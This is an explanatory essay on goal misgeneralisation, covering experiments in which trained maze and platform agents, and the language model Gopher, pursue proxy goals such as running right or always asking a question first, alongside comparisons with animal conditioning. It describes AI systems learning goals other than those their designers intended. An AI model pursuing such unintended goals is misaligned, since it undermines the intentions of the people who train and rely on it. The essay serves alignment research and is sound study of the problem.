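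In another example, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, the model asks the user for the values of exactly two unknowns in an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3, then evaluates it. The prompt also told the model to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not learned just to ask two questions. But when an expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user had replied.

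Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher could add the numbers, but in all ten examples in its prompt the model's first reply was a question, so it might have learned only that the first reply in such dialogues is a question. That rule about the form of the text would produce the same "What's 6?" without any goal of consulting the user. Gopher learned the task from the prompt, with no change to its weights, so ambiguous examples can mislead a system even without retraining.

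These cases show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Kaufmann, in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, asked how much adjustment the examples had needed. Rohin Shah replied from memory that the team had to experiment with the monster game quite a bit before it gave clean results. Other examples needed no adjustment, including one in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points, although it could observe the losses.

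### Keeping more than one goal open

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, tried to make use of the ambiguity in CoinRun. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then recorded images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. A proprietary algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose the intended reward function by looking at an image typical of each. The researchers trained one agent on the chosen candidate and another on the average of both.

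| Policy | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The original rewards fitted both candidates, so the person had to choose between them. This choice supplied a single bit of information, which was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two. A reward for reaching a tall wall would also have fitted the training levels. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders cannot check why it produced these two candidates, or whether it would find the relevant ones in a less familiar game.

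A success rate is poor evidence of an agent's goal, since even the agent trained to get the coin missed it in more than a quarter of the levels. The researchers therefore also looked at individual levels, including the one where the standard agent jumped against the wall. In the same situation, the new agent went back for the coin.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of the person. They trained a mouse in the corner maze, paused, and showed recordings of its behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of their queries, its response noted that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location. They then had the language model compare pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese in random places, and fitted a new reward function to its preferences. They continued training the mouse in the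 original mazes with this reward function.

The mouse generalised better for most sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but it did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner itself. This is probably because the shortest path to the cheese in those mazes was always the shortest path to the corner too, so the old and new reward functions favoured the same moves. A better reward function can't correct an agent's goal if the agent trains only in situations where the intended and learned goals lead to the same behaviour.

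### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues approached the problem by changing which levels the agent trains on. Their method uses regret, which is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible policy in a given level:

regret = best achievable average reward − average reward of this policy

In the corridor, a lamp-seeking agent has zero regret when the food is under the lamp. If the lamp is on square 5 and the food is on square 1, the agent earns 0 where 1 was possible, so its regret is 1. An algorithm that searches for high-regret levels therefore tends to find those where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, even if nobody has identified the proxy. The agent then trains on these levels more often.

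If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is provably within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the levels considered. The policy might still have learned something other than the intended goal, but within those levels the difference could lower its average reward by at most ε. The guarantee does not extend to other levels. The method also needs a trustworthy reward in the unusual levels, so the designers must already have decided which goal they intend.

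The share of training levels that had to separate the goals varied from game to game, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold. With ordinary random sampling, agents in a corner maze and a version of Keys and Chests misgeneralised until the share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. With regret-based methods, 1% was also enough in the corner maze.

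One of these methods did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. It estimated the best achievable reward in a level from the highest reward any agent had obtained there during training. Chests were scarce in the levels that distinguished the goals, so agents seldom got high rewards there by chance, and the method underestimated what was achievable. An agent that wasted time on keys could then appear to have low regret. Here, too, interpreting an agent's behaviour required knowing what it could have achieved.

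They also tested agents in a single maze, moving only the cheese. In some training conditions, the agent did well with the cheese in certain positions and poorly in others. It succeeded in more positions as the training method improved or the share of informative levels rose. An observer who tried only one position might call such an agent a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker, depending on the position. The map of positions for each condition came from a single trained agent, so the maps do not show how much the pattern would change if the same training were repeated.

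## How much do random seeds, image coding and training order change the apparent goal?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, they replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Both objects were in random places, so position could not explain the result. The agent appeared to be seeking yellow objects rather than lines.

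The researchers report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, here the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. If agents trained with different seeds all show the same preference, it probably comes from the training set-up rather than being particular to one network.

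*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with over 1,000 trained agents, and found that the seed alone could change an agent's preference.

### What reaches the agent's screen

They first noticed that the agent could not always see the line or the gem in the original maze. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64. In a large maze, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible to the agent in about half and the gem in about 20%. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of a preference for colour, because in many runs the agent may have been able to see only the gem.

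Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that never vanished when the image was shrunk. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. When they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

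Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, as if they were choosing mainly by shape, while others still went to the gem.

The likely explanation is the way computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line in either of those two channels. On a black background, this is what each channel contains:

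| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

For an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line is identical to the line it trained on, so it should prefer the green line to the gem. It can't detect a red line, so it should prefer the gem to the red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite in both tests. An observer who tested only the gem against the red line would conclude that the first agent's goal is colour and the second's is shape, although both have the same goal and detect it through different channels.

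To check this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where either channel was enough to find the line, so the choice between them was arbitrary. They then let the agents choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both channels. Each agent's preference predicted how it would choose between the yellow gem and the red line with an R² of 0.56, meaning that it accounted for 56% of the variation between agents.

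The textures in the original backgrounds contain more of some colours than others, which could make an object easier to detect in one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why agents trained on textured backgrounds so often chose the gem over the red line. If so, the backgrounds could lead different seeds to the same apparent preference for colour.

The channel account does not explain every result. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the line. A yellow line looks the same in that channel, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they do not know why.

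They also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. After testing every agent on 11 pairs of objects, they found exactly one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining competent. They had searched the data for anything unusual, so some of their outliers could be flukes. They dismiss one agent's circular preferences between three colours, which were very slight. However, a strong preference measured over 1,000 levels is unlikely to be noise. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

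### Equally good models that behave differently

The yellow line is another example of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines the problem in systems that classify images, process language and predict medical risks. It shows that the competing models can do equally well even on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, so the standard test on such data doesn't distinguish them.

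They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained information about the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model for those images would use them. We expect every well-trained copy of that system to have the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, nothing in the data favours the faulty solution, so copies can differ.

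Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one divided by the duration of infection. Early case numbers determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.25 a day fits both a transmission rate of 1.25 with infections that last one day and a transmission rate of 0.3 with infections that last 20 days. The first version predicts that about 2% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 53%. A program that fits the model to early cases will return one version or another depending on where its search starts.

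D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the seed. The copies' average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

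Another of their experiments is closer to the question of goals because it measured a tendency rather than accuracy. They trained a language model, BERT, five times from scratch and then adapted each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. The resulting models were about equally good at the task. The researchers then measured how strongly each model's gender associations for professions correlated with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Whether someone would describe a model as relying heavily on gender stereotypes might therefore depend on which one they examined.

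Retraining with new seeds can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because small changes to training produce only some of the models that would do equally well. In CoinRun, for instance, agents consistently ran to the right, although seeking the coin would have earned the same reward in training. So agreement between seeds is good evidence of what a particular training set-up tends to produce, but it doesn't show that the rewards selected that behaviour.

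### Training on one object, then another

Developers often train a system in several stages, and the order of those stages can also affect its apparent goal. Brown and Young, who tested whether agents' choices fit a single score per object, designed their experiment mainly to study this. Their agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. In each training stage, agents earned a point for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and lost a tenth of a point for every step that did not reach it. The goal objects came in 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes.

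The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made copies of every agent and trained each copy further on one of eight red or black objects, which gave another 96 agents. They left out blue objects at this stage because blue, like red, occupies a single colour channel and would have added little information. Their main analysis covers these 108 agents. For a second analysis, they added agents that had trained with a worthless distractor object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

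Some of the 24 objects in the tests had a colour or shape that had never earned a reward. The agents ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs of objects, and the researchers recorded how often the agents reached each object first and how often they reached neither within 200 steps.

Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Brown and Young connect the preference for shape to earlier findings that networks of this type tend to classify images by shape. But the agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line seemed to favour colour, so neither preference holds for trained agents in general. The preference can depend on the colours, shapes and backgrounds used.

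The first stage of training had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. Comparisons across all the two-stage agents showed the same pattern. An observer would therefore often be wrong to assume that the latest reward had replaced the earlier goal.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. This is plausibly because an agent already drawn to red objects reaches many red crosses without learning anything about crosses, so it has less to learn from the reward. This explanation fits the training records,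 in which performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents showed no drop because they already responded to a feature of the new goal.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from the list of objects it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. It simulates how these numbers would change during training and predicts the agent's choices from the result. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning helped inspire the method.

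In their notation, w is the list of hidden numbers, and φ is a list that has a 1 for each feature an object possesses and a 0 for the rest. A table of numbers called the saliency matrix, S, describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

which adds up the values of its colour and shape. The chance of choosing an object then follows the Boltzmann-rational model, with reaching nothing as an extra option worth 0.

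Simulated training increases the probability of reaching the rewarded object, but it also includes a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice. A number τ sets the size of this bonus. Together they push the object's value up when it is below 1/τ and down when it is above, so 1/τ acts as a target. If training without a distractor continues until the value reaches the target, the hidden numbers become

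w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here v is the object's value before this stage, Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ. The formula moves w to the nearest point where the rewarded object has its target value, an operation called projection.

The formula is simpler if all features are equally easy to learn and learning one doesn't affect the others. S is then the identity matrix, so multiplying a list by S leaves it unchanged, and the hidden numbers are the values of the features. Since every object has two features, each feature's value changes by half the gap between the object's current value and its target.

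Suppose the target is 2 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross closes a gap of 2, so red and cross each rise to 1. A red ring is now worth 1 because it is red, so training on it closes a gap of only 1 and adds 0.5 each to red and ring. The table also shows the result of training in the opposite order.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
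| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent trained on the red cross and then the red ring still prefers the cross, which has a value of 2.5 against the ring's 2, even though the ring was rewarded more recently. When the agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts that it will be the cross about 62% of the time. The second stage raised the value of the red cross, even though the agent met no crosses in it, because both objects are red. The ring shape gained only half the value it would have had without the earlier training.

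The formula also explains why the order mattered less when the goals shared no features. If the first object is a blue cross and the second a red ring, the first stage does not change the value of the second object, and all four features end at 1 in either order. In their experiments, Brown and Young found strong order effects only between goals that shared a feature.

Real agents do not learn all features equally well, so the researchers estimated S from the agents' choices, along with τ and a starting value. They fitted 57 numbers in total for all 298 agents. With the fitted matrix S, but still a target of 2 and starting values of 0, training on a red cross gives about 1.35 to cross and 0.65 to red. After further training on a red ring, the red cross has a value of about 2.4 and the red ring about 2, so the agent still prefers the cross under these more realistic assumptions.

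### How good are the predictions?

In 87.71% of pairs, the fitted model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.28%, so the earlier stage contained useful information. The model also performed well when the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and then applied it to agents with two, so it could not simply have memorised what a second stage does.

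These percentages leave out near-ties, in which the agent reached the two objects about equally often. If we first discard the runs in which the agent reached neither object, more pairs count as clear preferences, including some where the agent seldom reached either object, and the model's accuracy falls to 79.03%.

The evidence that the model captures training order is much weaker. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right for 87.10% of pairs, only 0.61 percentage points fewer than the full model. In the example above, that version would have to give crosses and rings the same value. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain a fairly small part of the differences in behaviour, and that their model may not yet describe those effects fully. The full model's success is therefore good evidence that an agent's past goals matter, but not that the projection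 formula correctly describes how one stage changes the next.

Their experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages, and each agent was trained with a single seed. Averaging over many agents partly makes up for the single seed, because random differences tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with individual cases. The agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds might have kept less of it with another seed, much as agents trained on the same yellow line came to prefer different objects.

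The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. This suits objects that the researchers built by combining colours and shapes, but a real goal may not split into separate values for each feature. Even for these objects, the assumption was only approximately right. Scoring each whole object separately described the agents' choices better, although it took 24 numbers per agent instead of 10.

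### Consistent preferences with accidental origins

Each agent can have orderly preferences even if agents' goals depend on seeds and training order. Brown and Young fitted a separate set of scores to each agent, with one score per object, and used them to predict its unseen choices. Their accuracy was 89.73%, averaged over nearly all 298 agents and again excluding near-ties. This high figure means that each agent's choices are consistent with one another, and it would be just as high if every agent ranked the objects differently.

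The two training orders in the table produce this situation. One agent always values the red cross more, and the other always values the red ring more. Both trained on the same two objects, so the difference comes entirely from which object each agent trained on first.

An agent can be consistent in this way without representing a goal. If a network has a tendency of one strength to move towards red and of another strength to move towards crosses, and the two add together, its choices between objects will fit a set of scores.

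The number of agents a researcher needs to test depends on the claim. To predict what one agent with fixed weights will choose, the researcher can test that agent and ignore its training history. To show that a training method produces agents that care about colour, or about the last goal they learned, the researcher needs to test many agents trained with different seeds and in different orders. The 89% preference for the yellow gem came from the first kind of test, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to retrain hundreds of agents to show how much of it was accidental.

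## How far does the comparison with animal conditioning hold?

Psychologists studying how animals learn from reward face a similar problem to researchers who test trained networks. They can see that a rat approaches a lamp, but not whether it wants the lamp, expects food there or is repeating a movement that earlier brought a reward. The comparison also has a mathematical basis, because the delta rule used to train the English verb network has the same form as the best-known model of animal conditioning.

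That model describes Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a light comes before food, whatever the animal does. In instrumental conditioning, the animal has to act to get the food. *Lecture 9* (Braun, 2020) describes the difference as passively expecting reinforcement or actively procuring it. Agents in mazes have to act, so applying the model to them already extends it beyond Pavlovian conditioning.

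### Learning from surprise

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model in 1972. Each signal i has a strength V_i, which measures how much the animal expects food after it. On each trial, the strength of every signal that is present changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

Here ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, which represents the animal's total expectation. The number λ is the strength that the outcome can support, say 1 when food arrives and 0 when it does not. The learning rate is the product of α_i, which depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β, which depends on the kind of food. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Navarro points out in *RW1972* that the model uses a single error for all signals and never changes how readily the animal learns about a signal.

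With a learning rate of 0.2, the associative strength of a light that comes before food rises from 0 to 0.2 on the first trial. The error is then 0.8, so the second trial adds 0.16 and brings the strength to 0.36. The gains shrink as the strength approaches 1, because the food becomes less surprising.

For a network with a single output, the delta rule is

Δw_i = η a_i (t − Σ_j a_j w_j)

where η is the learning rate, t is the correct output, and a_i is 1 if input i is on and 0 if it is off. If we replace weights with strengths and the correct output with λ, we get the Rescorla–Wagner equation. The verb network used a cruder version, with errors of only −1, 0 or 1. By 1995, according to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, equivalence to the model had become a benchmark for connectionist models.

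Even so, two systems with the same mathematics can behave differently. Dawson's *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* compares the model with a perceptron, a simple network whose inputs connect directly to its output. The two are formally equivalent, but their algorithms differ, so they can predict different results for some conditioning experiments.

The shared error term explains blocking, an effect that Leon Kamin found in rats in the late 1960s. Suppose an animal has learned that a light always precedes food, so the light has a strength of 1. The experimenter then presents a tone with the light before the food. The total expectation is already 1, so the error is 0 and the tone gains no strength. *Kamin's Blocking Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the original interpretation that an animal learns nothing about a new signal if it adds no significant information about the outcome.

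| Training, with a learning rate of 0.2 | Strength of light | Strength of tone |
|---|---|---|
| Light alone, one trial | 0.20 | 0 |
| Light alone, two trials | 0.36 | 0 |
| Light alone, until learning stops | 1 | 0 |
| Light alone until learning stops, then light and tone together | 1 | 0 |
| Light and tone together from the start, until learning stops | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, food follows the tone every time. An observer who saw only those trials could not tell that the tone had a strength of 0.5 in one animal and 0 in the other.

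### Blocking in maze agents

Something similar happened when Brown and Young trained a maze agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. The agent learned comparatively little about crosses. The Rescorla–Wagner equation predicts this, because red already accounts for part of the reward when the cross appears. If colours and shapes are equally noticeable, the cross shape ends up with an associative strength of 0.25, compared with 0.5 without the earlier training.

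The blocking is only partial because every object also had a shape, so the agent could not train on red alone. In Kamin's design, the animal has fully learned to predict the outcome from the first signal before the second appears.

Brown and Young also compared agents that had all trained in two stages. The new feature of the second goal gained much less value when the two goals shared their other feature than when they did not. Networks often become less able to learn anything new after long training, which would also leave crosses undervalued. But that general loss should have affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. A more specific effect, gradient starvation, is harder to rule out. Features that a network learns easily dominate the changes to its weights and suppress the learning of others. This is close to a description of blocking in machine learning terms.

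The resemblance extends to the equation in their predictive model. When there is no distractor, each step of simulated training changes the hidden numbers w in proportion to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

where v is the value of the rewarded object and p is the predicted chance of reaching it. The first bracket equals τ(1/τ − v), a prediction error with 1/τ in place of λ. The factor p(1 − p) has no counterpart in Rescorla and Wagner's equation. With a target of 2, it falls from 0.25 when the object is worth nothing to about 0.105 when the object reaches its target, which slows learning without changing where it stops.

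The equation also covers overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a signal when a more noticeable one accompanies it. The agent trained on a red cross responded mostly to crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond responded mostly to red. With the fitted saliency matrix, a target of 2 and starting values of 0, the equation gives red a value of about 0.65 when it accompanies a cross and about 1.12 when it accompanies a diamond.

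The comparison may also explain why one agent kept its preference for blue objects and diamonds after further training on a red cross. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never had the experience of reaching one and getting no reward. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the strength of an absent signal does not change. Researchers would have to put unrewarded blue diamonds in the second stage to find out how well the old preference resists unlearning.

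Many agents trained by reward also learn from surprise more literally. In actor-critic training, which Brown and Young also used, the critic's estimate corresponds to the animal's expectation. Once the critic's estimates are accurate and the actor always succeeds, the updates average roughly zero. This may partly explain why the CoinRun agent ignored coins. If running right had already earned all the available reward, there was little error left to teach the agent about the coin. Nobody can confirm this from the finished agent's behaviour, since an agent that never registered the coin would behave the same way.

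### Goals and habits

The Rescorla–Wagner model describes what an animal expects, but not what goal it pursues. In 1930, an experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed that animals can also learn things their behaviour doesn't reveal. They let three groups of hungry rats run through a maze once a day. The first group always found food at the end and made fewer errors every day. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found food only from the eleventh day on, and its errors then dropped almost at once to the first group's level. Those rats had evidently learned the layout without reward and used that knowledge when they had a reason to. Tolman called this latent learning.

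An agent trained only by reward would have trouble matching those rats. If no run earns a reward and the critic predicts none, the error is zero and training can't improve the agent's route. Agents that also learn to predict their next observation could do better, because they can learn the layout from unrewarded runs.

Tolman's rats changed their behaviour when food appeared. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the reverse procedure, the devaluation test, which lowers an outcome's value without further training the action. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter either lets the rat eat pellets until it is full or makes it ill after it eats them. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers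 anything.

Withholding the pellets is essential because otherwise the rat could learn to press less by tasting a pellet it now dislikes. Without them, it can press less only if it knows that the lever produces pellets and takes their current worth into account. Psychologists call an action that meets both conditions goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit, a response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

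Researchers also use contingency degradation, which changes the connection between action and outcome but not the outcome's value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding now prevents the reward. A goal-directed animal should stop responding, while an animal acting from habit should mostly continue.

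Moderately trained rats press a lever less for devalued pellets, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. This effect of long training has been hard to find in humans, so we cannot conclude that a network acts from habit just because it was trained for 200 million steps.

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough. They reported that people with three days of training kept pressing for that snack more than people with one day. De Wit and colleagues later found no effect of longer training in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals, with 6 training trials for one group and 99 for the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students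 that no more shocks would come there. They counted further presses of the pedal for that wrist as a sign of habit, and the group with longer training showed no stronger habits.

Small samples alone probably don't explain these failures. Each group had at least 24 people, which gave the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half as large as Tricomi's. Still, 99 trials in one session is a modest amount of practice, and they could have missed a smaller effect.

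*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits with a game on people's phones. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had the most training and earned the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning, which repeats rewarded actions without predicting their consequences, was associated with goal-directed behaviour. Model-based learning, which does predict consequences, was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. These results contradict the common view among researchers, who often associate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based learning. We therefore should not assume that an agent behaves habitually just because its training algorithm is model-free.

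The test can also make goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter doesn't fully devalue the outcome, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who is full but would still enjoy another crisp has a reason to press the key. A person may also keep pressing because their goal-directed control is weak rather than because their habit is strong. De Wit and colleagues favour this interpretation for people with compulsive disorders.

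### What a devaluation test on a network would require

Suppose researchers tried to devalue the coin in CoinRun by changing its reward from 10 points to 0. If the agent's weights were frozen, as they usually are in tests, its behaviour would not change. An animal that kept seeking a devalued reward might be acting from habit, but the same result would not show whether the agent was. The agent's only input is the screen, which does not show what a coin is worth, so even an agent that chose every move by predicting whether it would lead to a coin would keep collecting them.

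If the researchers instead resumed training with the new reward, the agent would probably change, but that wouldn't be a devaluation test either, because the agent would be learning from the consequences of its actions. Psychologists prevent such learning by withholding the pellets.

Most policies have nothing like hunger, which limits the comparison. A rat's body changes how much food is worth to it, and the rat can detect the change. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what an outcome is worth, and the policy does not have to receive the reward as an input. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that an animal's reward signals are evidence about a more basic value that its mind represents and tries to increase, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses a single number for both the signal and the value.

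A fair test would therefore have to give the agent a need. For example, the agent's screen could include a hunger gauge and a thirst gauge. The agent gains a point for eating when it is hungry and loses a point for eating when it is full, and drinking works the same way with thirst. The agent trains in two kinds of room.

In open rooms, food and water are visible and the gauges vary, so the agent can learn to leave food alone when it is full. In lever rooms, a left lever delivers food and a right lever delivers water, and neither is visible until the agent presses a lever. Both gauges always show a strong need in these rooms, so pressing either lever always brings a reward.

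For the test, the researchers freeze the weights, disconnect the levers and put the agent in a lever room with the hunger gauge showing "full". Training never rewarded the agent for choosing between levers according to a gauge. If it now avoids the left lever, it has probably combined two things it learned separately: that the left lever produces food, and that food is worthless to a full agent.

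The test needs levers because an agent that could see the food might pass without predicting anything. It could learn to approach food when one part of the screen is red and avoid it when that part is green. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with the thirst gauge and with many separately trained agents, since a single agent might just happen to favour the right lever when the gauge shows an unfamiliar reading.

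A failure would be harder to interpret. The gauges never varied in the lever rooms, so the agent may have learned to ignore them there. Its persistence could then come from a gap in its training, even if it predicts what each lever delivers. The researchers could reduce the ambiguity by adding a third kind of room with both hidden outcomes and varying gauges, but each such room would also make it easier for the agent to pass by memorising responses.

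Contingency degradation has the same problem. A rat learns over many presses that pressing a lever now prevents food, but a network with frozen weights can detect the change only if it is visible in the input or if the network retains memory between steps. Systems like Gopher, which learned its arithmetic task from its prompt, can learn during a test, so researchers would have to withhold outcomes from them, as they do with rats.

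Frozen weights also make a network easier to test repeatedly. Testing an animal changes it, so an experimenter gets only a few useful trials after devaluation. Researchers can run the same network through thousands of situations, restoring it to its original state each time. This lets them measure its behaviour far more precisely, although they can't rely on it to detect a change in its environment.

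### What animals bring with them

Early theories of conditioning treated signals, actions and rewards as largely interchangeable. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, reported in 1961 that this assumption often failed. They taught raccoons to put coins in a box for food. The raccoons did fairly well with one coin, but with two they held on to the coins and rubbed them together for minutes at a time, much as raccoons handle food before eating it. The rubbing delayed their reward, yet it got worse with training.

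John Garcia and Robert Koelling found in 1966 that rats connect some signals with certain outcomes much more easily than with others. They gave rats flavoured water, with a light and a click whenever the rat drank. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while rats that received shocks avoided the light and click but not the flavour. The Rescorla–Wagner model has only one number for how noticeable each signal is, so it can't represent a flavour that is a strong signal for illness and a weak one for shock.

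A network with random initial weights has no such inheritance, so specific findings about raccoons and rats do not transfer to it. But it has its own biases, because its design and the way it receives images make some features easier to learn than others, as happened with the red and green channels. The animal experiments are a reason to measure these biases before interpreting a network's choices, since they can't be inferred from the reward or the trainer's intentions. If a network has already been through other training, that training is a little like the raccoon's ancestry, because it gives the network tendencies that the current reward did not create.

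Another problem is the assumption that strengths add up. Animals can learn that a light or a tone alone means food, but that the two together mean no food. The basic Rescorla–Wagner model can't reproduce this, because two strengths of 1 can't add up to 0. Configural theories avoid the problem by assuming that animals learn about whole combinations. Brown and Young mention these theories as a possible source of better models, which makes sense because scores for whole objects described their agents more accurately than sums of scores for colours and shapes.

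The model also fails to predict what happens after extinction, the procedure in which a signal keeps appearing without food. With λ at 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the strength of the light falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and eventually to nearly 0. According to the model, the animal is then in the same state as one that never learned about the light. But Ivan Pavlov had already observed that a response can return after a rest, with no further training. It can also return when the animal moves away from the place where extinction happened. Both kinds of recovery imply that much of the original learning survived.

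This failure is useful to anyone testing networks because it shows that a learner can stop doing something in one setting without losing the tendency to do it. If a network's weights and inputs stay the same, its behaviour should not recover just because time passes. The return of a behaviour in a new place is a closer parallel. An agent trained to stop visiting lamps in one set of mazes may have learned to avoid lamps in general, or only in those mazes. Engineers could tell which by testing it in mazes that differ from the ones used for the correction.

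### Is reward what the agent wants?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposes thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater", a signal that changes the agent's weights so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. He argues that the everyday idea of reward, as something the learner enjoys and tries to get more of, misleads people about networks. A later note limits the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards its actions receive.

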